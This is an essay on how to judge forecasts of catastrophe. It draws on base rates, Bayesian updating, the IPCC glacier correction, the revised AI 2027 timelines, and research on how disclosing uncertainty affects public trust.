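The most common lesson people take from Ehrlich is that forecasts of doom fail, so the next one will too. This base-rate argument has some merit. Suppose someone lists 30 forecasts of global catastrophe whose deadlines have passed, and none came true. Laplace's formula then gives the next one a 1/32 chance, or about 3%. That is a good reason to doubt someone who is 90% sure of disaster, but a much weaker reason to doubt someone who puts the chance at 10%, and it doesn't justify putting the chance at zero.

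The 3% figure is also only a starting point. To stay there, the sceptic would have to show that the evidence for the new forecast is no better than what earlier forecasters offered.

The probabilities that earlier forecasters gave matter too. If 20 people each gave a different catastrophe a 10% chance, and their forecasts were accurate and independent, there was a 12% chance that none of the catastrophes would happen. Seeing none happen would therefore be only mild evidence that the forecasters exaggerated. If each had said 90%, it would be very strong evidence. A list of past extinction forecasts can't contain a success, because nobody would be left to record it, so for small risks its failures provide as little evidence as the same number of years without a catastrophe.

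Inferring from past failures is fairest when the forecasts share a method. *Reason* magazine objects to Ehrlich's later warnings about mass extinction by citing earlier ones, including a 1970 prediction that 75% to 80% of animal species would be gone by 1995. Those forecasts concern the same quantity, so their failure is a good reason to ask what has changed in the newer estimates. Similarly, anyone who multiplies population growth by present consumption and compares the result with a fixed supply repeats Ehrlich's reasoning, and should expect similar failures unless they allow for new supplies and substitutes.

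Ehrlich's famines are much less relevant to AI or engineered pandemics, because higher crop yields would not prevent either. Lists of "forecasts of doom" group predictions by how alarming they sound, and usually leave out warnings that came true. Engineers at the company that made *Challenger*'s boosters argued against the launch the night before. In 2004 officials rehearsed for a hurricane that would flood New Orleans, and Katrina flooded the city the next year. In September 2019 an international panel warned that the world was unprepared for a fast-moving respiratory pandemic. None of these was a forecast of the end of the world, but neither were many of the failed predictions on these lists.

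Alarmed people can cherry-pick cases just as easily. They could list failed reassurances, such as those from the Shuttle managers and those about the *Titanic*, but the list would be equally weak evidence about whether the next reassurance is wrong.

Even a narrower reference class can give opposite answers, depending on the period it covers. In 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that people would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Forecasts from that period suggest that AI always arrives later than its supporters expect. Forecasts since 2021 suggest the reverse, because superforecasters and most experts have underestimated AI's progress in that time. The recent forecasts are probably the better guide because they concern the kind of AI that companies are building now, but someone who mentions only one period is hiding a choice that determines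 the answer.

A practical check is to write the rule for including cases before looking at their outcomes, then count every case that fits. The rule should specify the mechanism, the stated probability and the deadline. Cases in which people clearly removed the danger should go in a separate column. If a small, reasonable change to the rule reverses the conclusion, as adding foreign reactors did for the *Reactor Safety Study*, the past cases don't support a confident answer either way.

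## Should a forecaster who revises be trusted more or less?

In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2030, later than the date in AI 2027. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated the change as proof that the forecast had never been sound. A year later Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates earlier again, and some readers complained that the change came months late. Forecasters have to revise to take account of new evidence, but revising after every miss may be a way to avoid being tested. The size, direction and content of the revisions help to show which is happening.

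### How a rational forecast moves

Forecasters should immediately make any change they expect, so today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold next month, weighted by how likely each is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and *Divisible Updating* notes that beliefs updated by Bayes' rule have it. For example, a forecaster at 10% might see a one in three chance of moving to 20% and a two in three chance of moving to 5%. A fall is more likely than a rise, but the rise would be bigger, so the average is still 10%.

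A forecast with a deadline can need revising simply because time has passed without the event. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance within a decade, at a constant yearly risk, should be down to about 5% after five quiet years. We should expect a series of small reductions from that forecaster, and they don't mean the forecaster has abandoned the original view. A predicted date can move later for the same reason.

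A long run of revisions in one direction suggests slow updating. If rises and falls are equally likely, eight moves in a row the same way happen less than 1% of the time. Often the forecaster should have jumped from 10% to 50% but went up five points at a time. Anyone who noticed the habit could make a better forecast by predicting where the forecaster would be in six months and using that number now. In *Forecasting Forecasts* (2015), Hohle and Teigen found that people who see an expert raise a probability expect the expert to raise it again, which makes sense only if the expert updates too slowly.

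### How much movement is too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, worked out how far a rational forecaster should move in total. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. Call today's probability p and tomorrow's q. Because the average of q is p:

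average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p² = p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q)

The left side is the expected movement and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. The two are also equal at every later step, so their totals are equal. No uncertainty is left once everyone knows the outcome, so the expected total movement over the life of a question equals the initial uncertainty, p(1 − p). For a forecast that starts at 10%, the expected total movement is 0.09.

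Suppose a forecaster goes from 10% to 30%, back to 10%, up to 30% and back to 10%. Each change of 0.2 adds 0.04, so the total movement is 0.16. That is more than the initial uncertainty of 0.09, even though the forecaster ends up exactly as uncertain as before.

A single forecast that goes from 10% to 30% and back twice proves little about the forecaster. A rational forecaster at 10% can reach 30% up to one time in three, and can fall from 30% back to 10% up to seven times in nine, so rational updating could produce both round trips up to 7% of the time. Total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, also depends heavily on luck. A forecaster who stays at 10% until the outcome is known moves 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, which averages 0.09.

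Many paths can reveal overreaction. Suppose a forecaster's total movement, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, averages 0.16 over 100 independent questions that all started at 10%. If movement varies between questions as much as it does for the forecaster who waits, the excess of 0.07 over the expected 0.09 is about three standard errors, so luck is a poor explanation. Over ten questions, the same excess would be less than one standard error.

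Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to real forecasts and found that people's predictions of geopolitical events moved too much. One possible reason is that people give too little weight to what they believed before. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) shows that such a person's beliefs will mostly reflect the latest news. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) shows that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most news about a possible catastrophe is weak evidence, so we should expect forecasters to revise too much after ordinary headlines and too little after the rare event that should change their minds.

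The movement test can miss slow updating. A forecaster who climbs from 10% to 100% in nine equal steps moves exactly 0.09 in total, so we also need to look at the direction of the changes.

### Revisions that protect and revisions that predict

The content of a revision matters as much as its size. Lakatos thought that scientists protect a theory's "hard core" by changing the assumptions around it, and he called theories progressive if they keep predicting new facts. Protecting the core is often reasonable. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within one degree of his predicted position. He later tried to explain Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Both times he protected Newton's theory and gave astronomers a place to look.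 If he had added that Vulcan was invisible, he would have protected the theory without making a prediction that observation could refute.

If a predicted financial crash doesn't come, the forecaster might say that central banks delayed it. This revision is useful if the forecaster adds that countries without central bank support should already be in trouble, or that the crash will follow within two years of the support ending. Without such a prediction, the forecaster could keep giving the same explanation no matter how long the crash failed to come.

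Tetlock and colleagues point out that both sides of the debate about long-range forecasting can explain away unwelcome results. Sceptics can put any success down to luck or easy questions, and defenders can blame any failure on rushed forecasters or an immature science. Tetlock and colleagues propose that the two sides design a study together and make "reputational bets" before seeing the results. Each side would state how probable it thinks each result is and how much that result would change its mind.

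In one of their examples, sceptics give a 10% chance that experts will show a clear advantage on forecasts more than 25 years ahead, and defenders give 50%. An onlooker who initially thought the two sides equally credible should put the probability that the defenders are right at 83% if the advantage appears and 36% if it doesn't. In another example, the sceptics expect no advantage, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the defenders expect an advantage of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both expectations follow bell curves, a result of 0.4 would favour the defenders by a factor of about 800, while a result of 0.1 would hardly favour either side.

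Reviewers would then fill in a scorecard on how each side behaves. "Threat deflection" measures how forcefully people explain away an unwelcome result, and "generativity" measures whether their explanations lead to new hypotheses that others can test. Defenders who blame poor working conditions, and predict how much better conditions would improve accuracy, score high on both. People who back out of a bet without offering a testable reason fail. Tetlock and colleagues admit that the grading is partly subjective, since one reviewer may consider an explanation generative while another calls it a fishing expedition.

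For forecasts of extinction, the bets would have to be about nearer events on which people with different long-run views disagree.

### The Himalayan glaciers

The IPCC's 2007 volume on the impacts of climate change gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. Glaciologists knew this was impossible, because the larger glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and were thinning far too slowly. The IPCC had taken the claim from a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which relied on a 1999 article in *New Scientist*. The accompanying figures seem to come from a 1996 study that gave the year 2350 and covered glaciers worldwide outside the polar regions.

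Reviewers had questioned the IPCC's 2035 estimate for glacier loss before publication, but the IPCC did not deal with their comments properly. In November 2009 its chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed an Indian government paper that disputed rapid glacier loss as "voodoo science". Two months later the IPCC conceded that the estimate was poorly substantiated and that it had not applied its own standards. It stood by its broader conclusion that shrinking glaciers would reduce water supplies. Its summary for governments had included that conclusion but not the 2035 date.

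This defence was fair, but it didn't settle how far to trust the rest of the volume, because the same review process had covered every page. Settling that required checking other pages, which the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency did for the volume's conclusions about regional impacts. In July 2010 it reported finding no errors that undermined the main conclusions, though the reasons for some were hard to trace.

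The UN and the IPCC also asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In August 2010, the council reported that the process had worked well overall, but that authors had expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them. It called for stronger checks that authors respond to reviewers. Over the next year or so, the IPCC tightened its rules on sources from outside scientific journals, revised its guidance on stating uncertainty, and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a protocol for correcting errors.

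The IPCC's 2010 correction withdrew a false date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers, but it did not show that the glaciers were safe. A 2019 assessment of the region projected that the region would lose about a third of its ice by 2100 even if the world limits warming to 1.5 degrees. Observers in 2010 should have trusted the IPCC's individual statements about impacts somewhat less until those statements had been checked, but they had little reason to change their view of global warming.

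### The changing dates of AI 2027

The people behind AI 2027 have revised their forecasts far more often. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

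| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which looks like slow updating. In July 2022 he admitted he had badly underestimated AI's progress on two tests, but he moved his median only ten years earlier, then another nineteen over the next three years. The revisions are less damning when expressed as probabilities. In 2021 he gave transformative AI slightly more than a 10% chance by 2036, and by mid-2024 he gave AGI about a 50% chance by the same year. If we treat the two milestones as the same, a rational forecaster's estimate could rise that much up to one time in five.

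Both men then moved their dates later. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years in the nine months to January 2026, so the passage of time accounts for less than a third of the change. He thought progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. Several newspapers exaggerated the shift by measuring it from 2027, the scenario's most likely year, instead of from the old medians. The group contributed to the confusion. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by the launch, but the group kept the story in 2027, partly because it would be "annoying to change", as Astral Codex Ten admitted at the time.

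### A disputed curve

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) found many problems with the model behind the dates, chiefly a growth curve with little evidence for it. The model gave a substantial chance that each doubling of the length of task AI can do would take 10% less time than the one before. That curve reaches infinity after ten times the first doubling time. If the first doubling takes five months, AI goes from one-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks in 34 months. If AI had started at one-second tasks, it would still get there in 46 months. With ordinary exponential growth, starting at one second would add almost five years instead of one. Because AI's current ability affects the date so little, the date depends mostly on the choice of curve. *The practical value of flawed models* also reports finding the curve suspicious and setting its probability to about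 zero when running the code.

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had publicised didn't represent the model's typical results, and they dropped one of their arguments for the curve. Lifland also accepted that the number of inputs they had to guess was a reason to distrust the forecast. But they kept the curve and their conclusion that AI might well surpass human programmers by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

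They have since replaced that model. By August 2026, the new one used three methods to estimate when AI would automate coding, based on the length of coding tasks AI can do, how much it speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three "independently" gave nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the same few people guessed the inputs for each method, and AI Futures Project acknowledged that their existing views might have biased those guesses.

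Two other changes that August were more protective of the forecasts. The scenario's biggest miss was on a survey measure of how important the public considers AI. The group wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader objected that people who work on AI mostly notice others who are interested in it. The reply conceded that, without other information, readers should trust the chosen measure over the group's impressions. The group also said its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer, but the group could use it to excuse any missed date unless it says beforehand what would count as a slowdown.

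### The latest version

The dates began to move earlier again in April 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the medians for AGI forward by about a year and a half because AI coding had improved faster than expected. The biggest change came on November 10, after METR, the independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

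They all now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist by the end of that year. Their explanation of the miss is preliminary. They list several possible faults in the model but don't firmly conclude which one was responsible.

This is a productive revision in Lakatos's sense, because it makes a bold prediction that can be checked within about a year. It also rests heavily on an uncertain estimate that overall acceleration is 1.7 times, and METR would not be surprised by any value between 1.3 and 3. One of the group's methods keeps only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 estimate, so their agreement with it is no evidence for the model, which only later data can test.

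The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new dates are a step in the right direction but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also argues that people are now catching up with an acceleration the companies had been describing for months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite conclusion from data about real work inside OpenAI and Google, where by his figures the length of real research task that AI can do is falling further behind AI 2027's path. Naam and the AI 2027 group expect different results from the same kind of measurement, so they could agree now on what to measure and what each expects by mid-2027.

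### Does admitting an error cost trust?

Experiments suggest that revising a claim usually harms a person's reputation less than refusing to. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that other researchers had failed to replicate a finding. The scientists overestimated the damage to the original researcher's reputation, and admitting the error did less harm than not admitting it. In surveys by Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), 4,786 American adults judged scientists more by how they responded to a failed replication than by whether the original result was true. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) ran two experiments with 702 people in total, who found researchers more trustworthy when they criticised their own work and planned to improve it. Much of the difference seems to have come from people trusting researchers less when they refused to do this.

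Corrections can still lower trust when people hadn't known there was an error. When Freitag and colleagues (2023) tested media corrections on nearly 3,000 Americans, the corrections made people's beliefs more accurate but reduced their trust in the outlet. This is compatible with the studies of scientists, which mostly compared people who admitted a known error with people who denied it, because an outlet that publishes a correction also reveals the mistake. This gives forecasters a reason to keep quiet about errors that nobody else has noticed.

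The evidence on changed forecasts is more mixed. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) showed people pairs of original and revised snowfall forecasts and asked them whether to close schools. Inaccurate forecasts reduced trust, but inconsistent ones unexpectedly increased it slightly, perhaps because people took the change as a sign that the weather was uncertain. Kreps and Kriner (2020) ran five survey experiments on Covid forecasts with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty could raise support at first, but a later reversal could cancel the gain or reduce trust in science.

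None of these studies tested forecasts of extinction. They also measured how much people trusted someone, which can differ from how much that person should be trusted, because a forecaster could learn to apologise well without becoming more accurate.

### Self-gradings and real corrections

Some forecasters publish their own scores. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48% if only full hits count and 67% if partial hits count fully. For the ten predictions made in 2025, the range is 20% to 70%, because five were partial hits. The forecasters grade themselves, and their predictions have no probabilities attached, so we can't measure calibration. But they publish a reason for every verdict, never edit the original wording, and count predictions that come true late as misses.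 In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the American trade war with China. Chips didn't become central to American export controls until 2022, so the prediction remains a miss.

Even a reader who can't judge the subject can check whether a correction is real. The original should be dated and available to compare with the new version. AI 2027 still carries its date of April 3, 2025, and labels a later note about the medians as an addition. The correction should also say exactly what was wrong. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* does this well. Its author had expected AI to manage easily checked software tasks about four times as long as those it could manage on METR's standard tests, found that the figure was about twenty times, and pointed readers to the old prediction.

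Forecasters should then say how the error changes their conclusion, as Lifland did when he moved his date by two years. Some errors change little, but if a conclusion stays the same after repeated mistakes are found, it probably never depended on the evidence. Ideally, forecasters also change their method, because otherwise they can make the same mistake again. Reviewers had questioned the 2035 date before the IPCC published it, so stronger checks that authors answer their reviewers might well have stopped it. The AI 2027 group has not yet worked out why its model missed the acceleration of 2026, so its new dates may contain the same fault.

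## Does openness about weak evidence earn trust?

Forecasts of catastrophe mostly rest on weak evidence, and forecasters have to decide how openly to say so. Openness might win people's trust because it looks honest, or lose it because it gives them reasons to doubt. But being trusted is different from deserving trust, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks people often confuse the two. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, she calls trust a response that we should try to align with trustworthiness. In the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she says that audits which encourage trust in the untrustworthy aren't worth having.

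By that standard, a disclosure can succeed even if it lowers trust. If an estimate of pandemic risk depends on two small studies, readers who learn this should rely less on the estimate. The disclosure fails if they still trust strong and weak estimates equally.

### How likely, and how well supported

The chance of rolling a total of three with two dice is about 6%. In September 2026, the Automated AI Risk Outlook also gave a 6% chance that an AI-caused catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050. New information won't change the dice figure, but the AI figure could easily change because it depends on how much credence the forecaster gives to grimmer and milder scenarios. Someone who hears only "6%" can't tell the two cases apart, so some institutions state the quality of the evidence separately from the probability.

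The IPCC asks its authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Together these give a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Probability has its own scale, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, has four levels, from very low to high. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Raters then lower the grade if the studies are biased, inconsistent, imprecise or only indirectly relevant, or if unfavourable results probably went unpublished. They can raise it for a few reasons, such as a very large effect.

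American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which defines seven probability bands, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). Analysts can also say how confident they are in a judgment, but to avoid confusing readers, they must not put the confidence level and the probability in the same sentence.

We can try all three on the AI forecast, together with the 2% that the Forecasting Research Institute's human experts gave for the same event. Reasonable ratings would look something like this:

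| System | How likely | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | "Very unlikely", if the authors gave a likelihood at all | Limited evidence and low agreement, so low or very low confidence |
| GRADE | No verbal scale of probability | Very low, because the evidence is indirect and inconsistent |
| US intelligence | "Very unlikely" for 6%, "almost no chance" for 2% | Low confidence, with the reasons |

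The IPCC's ratings show that the evidence is thin and the experts are divided, but authors are supposed to give a likelihood for an event only when they have high or very high confidence. Readers might therefore learn that confidence is low without learning whether the risk is nearer 6% or 0.006%.

GRADE explains more about why the evidence is poor, but almost any forecast of an unprecedented event would get the lowest grade, so the grades can't separate careful forecasts from careless ones.

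The intelligence standard seems the most useful here, because it keeps the probability and also has analysts state the assumptions a judgment depends on and, where appropriate, the signs that would change it. Its verbal labels for probabilities are less helpful. They make 2% and 6% sound further apart than they are, and "very unlikely" sounds reassuring even when it describes a 6% chance that some 800 million people will die.

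A confidence rating is also only as reliable as the judgment of the people who give it. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Inspectors later concluded that Iraq had ended them years earlier.

### Ranges, words and labels

Scientists and officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people, and a fifth on the BBC News website, that tested this. In the first, people read a short text about British unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. One group saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A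 third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

Trust in the number averaged 4.5 out of 7 when the text didn't mention uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal statement. The combined results of the four online experiments, in standard deviations, were:

| Compared with no mention of uncertainty | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
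|---|---|---|---|
| Range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal statement | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.15 is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the range would trust the number less about 54% of the time. For the verbal statement, it would be about 65%. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the source. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. Adding a range to the headline figure made no significant difference to their trust in the number or the statisticians.

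These numbers described the present or the past, and most of the ranges were narrow. One experiment used a wide range, reporting that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. The range didn't significantly reduce trust in the number, but writing it as "±99,000" did.

Other studies suggest that showing large uncertainty can reduce trust. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) found that blurring a map's symbols to show high uncertainty reduces trust, though blurring them to show low uncertainty may not. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites an experiment in which people trusted scientists less when an estimate of future Covid deaths came as a range. A forecast of extinction is more like that estimate than like an unemployment figure, and honest ranges for it can run from 0.1% to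 20%.

Telling people that the evidence behind a claim is poor can reduce their trust in it. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, showed Americans a graphic about whether eye protection reduces the spread of Covid. In the second of their two trials, with 1,191 people, trust in the information averaged 4.48 out of 7 with no label, 4.68 when a label called the evidence high quality and 4.07 when it called the evidence low quality. The low-quality label reduced trust by 0.25 standard deviations compared with no label. The high-quality label made no significant difference, so people seem to treat unlabelled evidence as if it were good.

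Schneider and colleagues see an ethical dilemma, because honesty about weak evidence could discourage people from protecting themselves. In their first trial, people who saw the low label were somewhat less willing to wear eye protection than people who saw the high label, though the second trial didn't confirm this. But the medical review behind the graphic had rated the evidence as low, so people who saw no label were trusting it too much, and the low label corrected that.

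Openness doesn't always reduce trust, even openness about the quality of the evidence. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared persuasive messages about Covid vaccines and nuclear power with balanced ones that admitted risks and uncertainties. People found the balanced messages at least as trustworthy.

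An uncertainty label can't help people who misunderstand it. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 995 people in the United States and Norway who had read about a trial of wearing glasses to prevent Covid. Among Americans who saw no margin of error, 21% correctly judged how uncertain the benefit was when the text didn't mention uncertainty. GRADE's standard wording raised this to 33% and plainer wording to 37%. In Norway, only the plainer wording seemed to help. Margins of error were even harder to understand, and 73% of the people who saw one failed to pick the statement that matched it.

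### Disagreement and later bad news

People seem to dislike uncertainty most when experts disagree. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes research in which half the experts said that studies linked aluminium to Alzheimer's disease and half denied it. People trusted these experts less than when all of them agreed that the link was uncertain. A divided panel on AI risk could therefore probably gain trust by saying that its members all find the question uncertain. But if half of them put the risk at 20% and half at 0.1%, that statement would be misleading, and it would hide the disagreement, which readers need to know about to respond to new evidence.

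Hiding disagreement among experts may not even persuade the people who are hardest to convince. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) cites a study in which greater expert agreement increased support for a policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among those who didn't, perhaps because the agreement looked like collusion. The paper also describes a Canadian experiment about a fictitious microbe in tap water. The evidence was disputed, but people trusted the government marginally more when it called the microbe a potential risk and recommended precautions.

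False certainty may reduce trust later. In a trial about Covid vaccines, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* compared a confident announcement giving a single figure for effectiveness with one that gave a range and explained the uncertainty. According to Gretton and Mastroianni, trust generally fell when people learned that the vaccine worked less well than announced, but it fell less among those who had heard the uncertain version. Vaccine officials therefore have a selfish reason to be honest, since the bad news may arrive within months. That reason is weaker for forecasts about 2100, because someone who exaggerates the evidence can keep the extra trust for an entire career before the outcome is known.

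### What false alarms do

Warnings that don't come true might also reduce trust. Tornado warnings provide unusually good data on this because about three-quarters of American ones are false alarms and the share varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties across the country from 1986 to 2004. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a similar tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more.

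Surveys haven't consistently found that false alarms make people stop listening to warnings. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. On average, respondents thought that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms; the true figure was about 87%. Their guesses didn't correlate with the real ratio in their county, and the real ratio didn't predict whether they reported taking shelter or other precautions. An earlier national survey, however, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to act.

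Deaths are a better measure than people's memories of what they did. But if residents don't know how often local warnings are wrong, it is harder to see how the false alarms could cause the deaths. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter couldn't measure. False alarms probably have some effect, though its size is uncertain.

An experiment can separate false alarms from everything else. For a doctoral thesis, LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had students decide on each of 60 winter nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid gave advice, and LeClerc varied how high the chance had to be before it recommended salt. The table covers 354 students, less a control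 group that got no advice:

| Aid recommends salt at | False alarms, as a share of its warnings | Freezing nights it missed, out of 18 | Money left if a student always followed it | Average trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | $14,000 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | $15,000 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | $10,000 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | $0 | 2.76 |

Trust rose as false alarms fell, even though the aid with the fewest false alarms gave the worst advice. It missed most of the freezing nights, and anyone who always followed it ended with nothing. A forecaster who wants to be trusted could respond by warning less often, but this would make the forecasts less trustworthy.

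Adding the probability of freezing to the advice worked better. With the 20% aid, students who also saw the probability followed the advice more closely and made better decisions, cutting their average expected cost from $1,050 a night to $991. Their trust also seemed to rise, from 2.42 to 2.83, though this could have been chance. Reducing false alarms from 64% to 60% had no significant effect on any of these. The published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), also reports that decisions were worse at the highest and lowest false-alarm rates.

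Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten separate disasters a 10% chance, and one of them happens. If the public was told each time that disaster was coming, it will count nine false alarms, but if it was told "10%" each time, the result matches the forecasts. However, the students had 60 nights of feedback to learn this from, and nobody gets that with catastrophes.

### What an outsider needs in order to check

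Surveys can show whether people trust a forecaster, but someone has to check the forecaster's work to find out whether that trust is deserved. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2012) describes an attempt to do this for an investor in a planned multibillion-dollar railway. The forecaster, a large international consultancy, predicted 14.1 million passengers in the first year and gave only a 5% chance of a shortfall of 15% or more. About 80% of 61 comparable railways had fallen short of their forecasts by at least that much.

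The consultancy listed more than 20 similar forecasts among its credentials. When the investor asked how accurate they had been, it provided no results, saying that nobody had collected them or that they were confidential. It also didn't supply the data behind its claimed rate of passenger growth. But Flyvbjerg had results for two of the listed projects. The consultancy had overestimated first-year demand by 500% on one, which carried a sixth of the passengers forecast, and by 175% on the other. The median overestimate for comparable railways was 96%. These two projects may not be typical, but the consultancy could have produced the other results if they were better.

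A list of past projects shows a forecaster's experience, but judging accuracy requires a complete record of results. A forecaster who is right 30% of the time and has made 20 forecasts has a 76% chance of having been right at least five times, and so could probably show a client five successes and no failures. If the client picked the five at random beforehand, the chance that all of them were right would be about 0.2%.

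Most catastrophic forecasts have no track record yet, so outsiders need to see how the forecaster reached the number. Data and code let them repeat the calculation, which is how titotal found the suspicious growth curve in the model behind AI 2027. A list of assumptions lets them change one at a time and see whether the answer depends on it. A forecaster should also publish the objections of colleagues and reviewers, since these often identify the weakest part of the forecast, as they did with the IPCC's date for the Himalayan glaciers.

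A checker can use a forecaster's funding and other interests to judge which way a forecast is likely to lean, though they don't show that it is wrong. Ordinary readers may make little use of this information. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, a set of studies from 2025, found that people judging a disagreement between scientists were relatively insensitive to signs of conflicting interests. Disclosing these interests is still worthwhile because a journalist or rival forecaster can follow them up.

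### Openness that is hard to fake

Careless forecasters can say that a forecast is highly uncertain as easily as careful ones can, so the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of trustworthiness. Readers may also ignore such statements. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers about AI, collected 378 ratings of paragraphs of advice and found that people generally considered the advice credible whatever the disclaimer, with average trust of 3.94 out of 5.

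A disclosure is a better reason to trust a forecaster if it would hurt a bad forecaster more than a good one. Publishing working code poses little risk to a forecaster with a sound model but will embarrass one with a flawed model if somebody competent runs it. If nobody does, a forecaster can publish thousands of lines of code and get credit for openness without the risk. Paying critics for the mistakes they find, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did with titotal, makes it more likely that somebody will check.

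Refusing to disclose a track record can be evidence too, but its strength depends on what other forecasters do. Suppose that, when a client asks, 80% of forecasters with good records disclose them and only 10% of those with bad records do. A forecaster with a bad record is then 4.5 times as likely to refuse as one with a good record. If hardly anyone discloses, say 10% of the good and 5% of the bad, the ratio is only 1.06. Flyvbjerg reports that forecasters rarely provide their results, so one consultancy's silence was weak evidence by itself. Silence would be much stronger evidence if investors routinely refused to pay for forecasts without a record.

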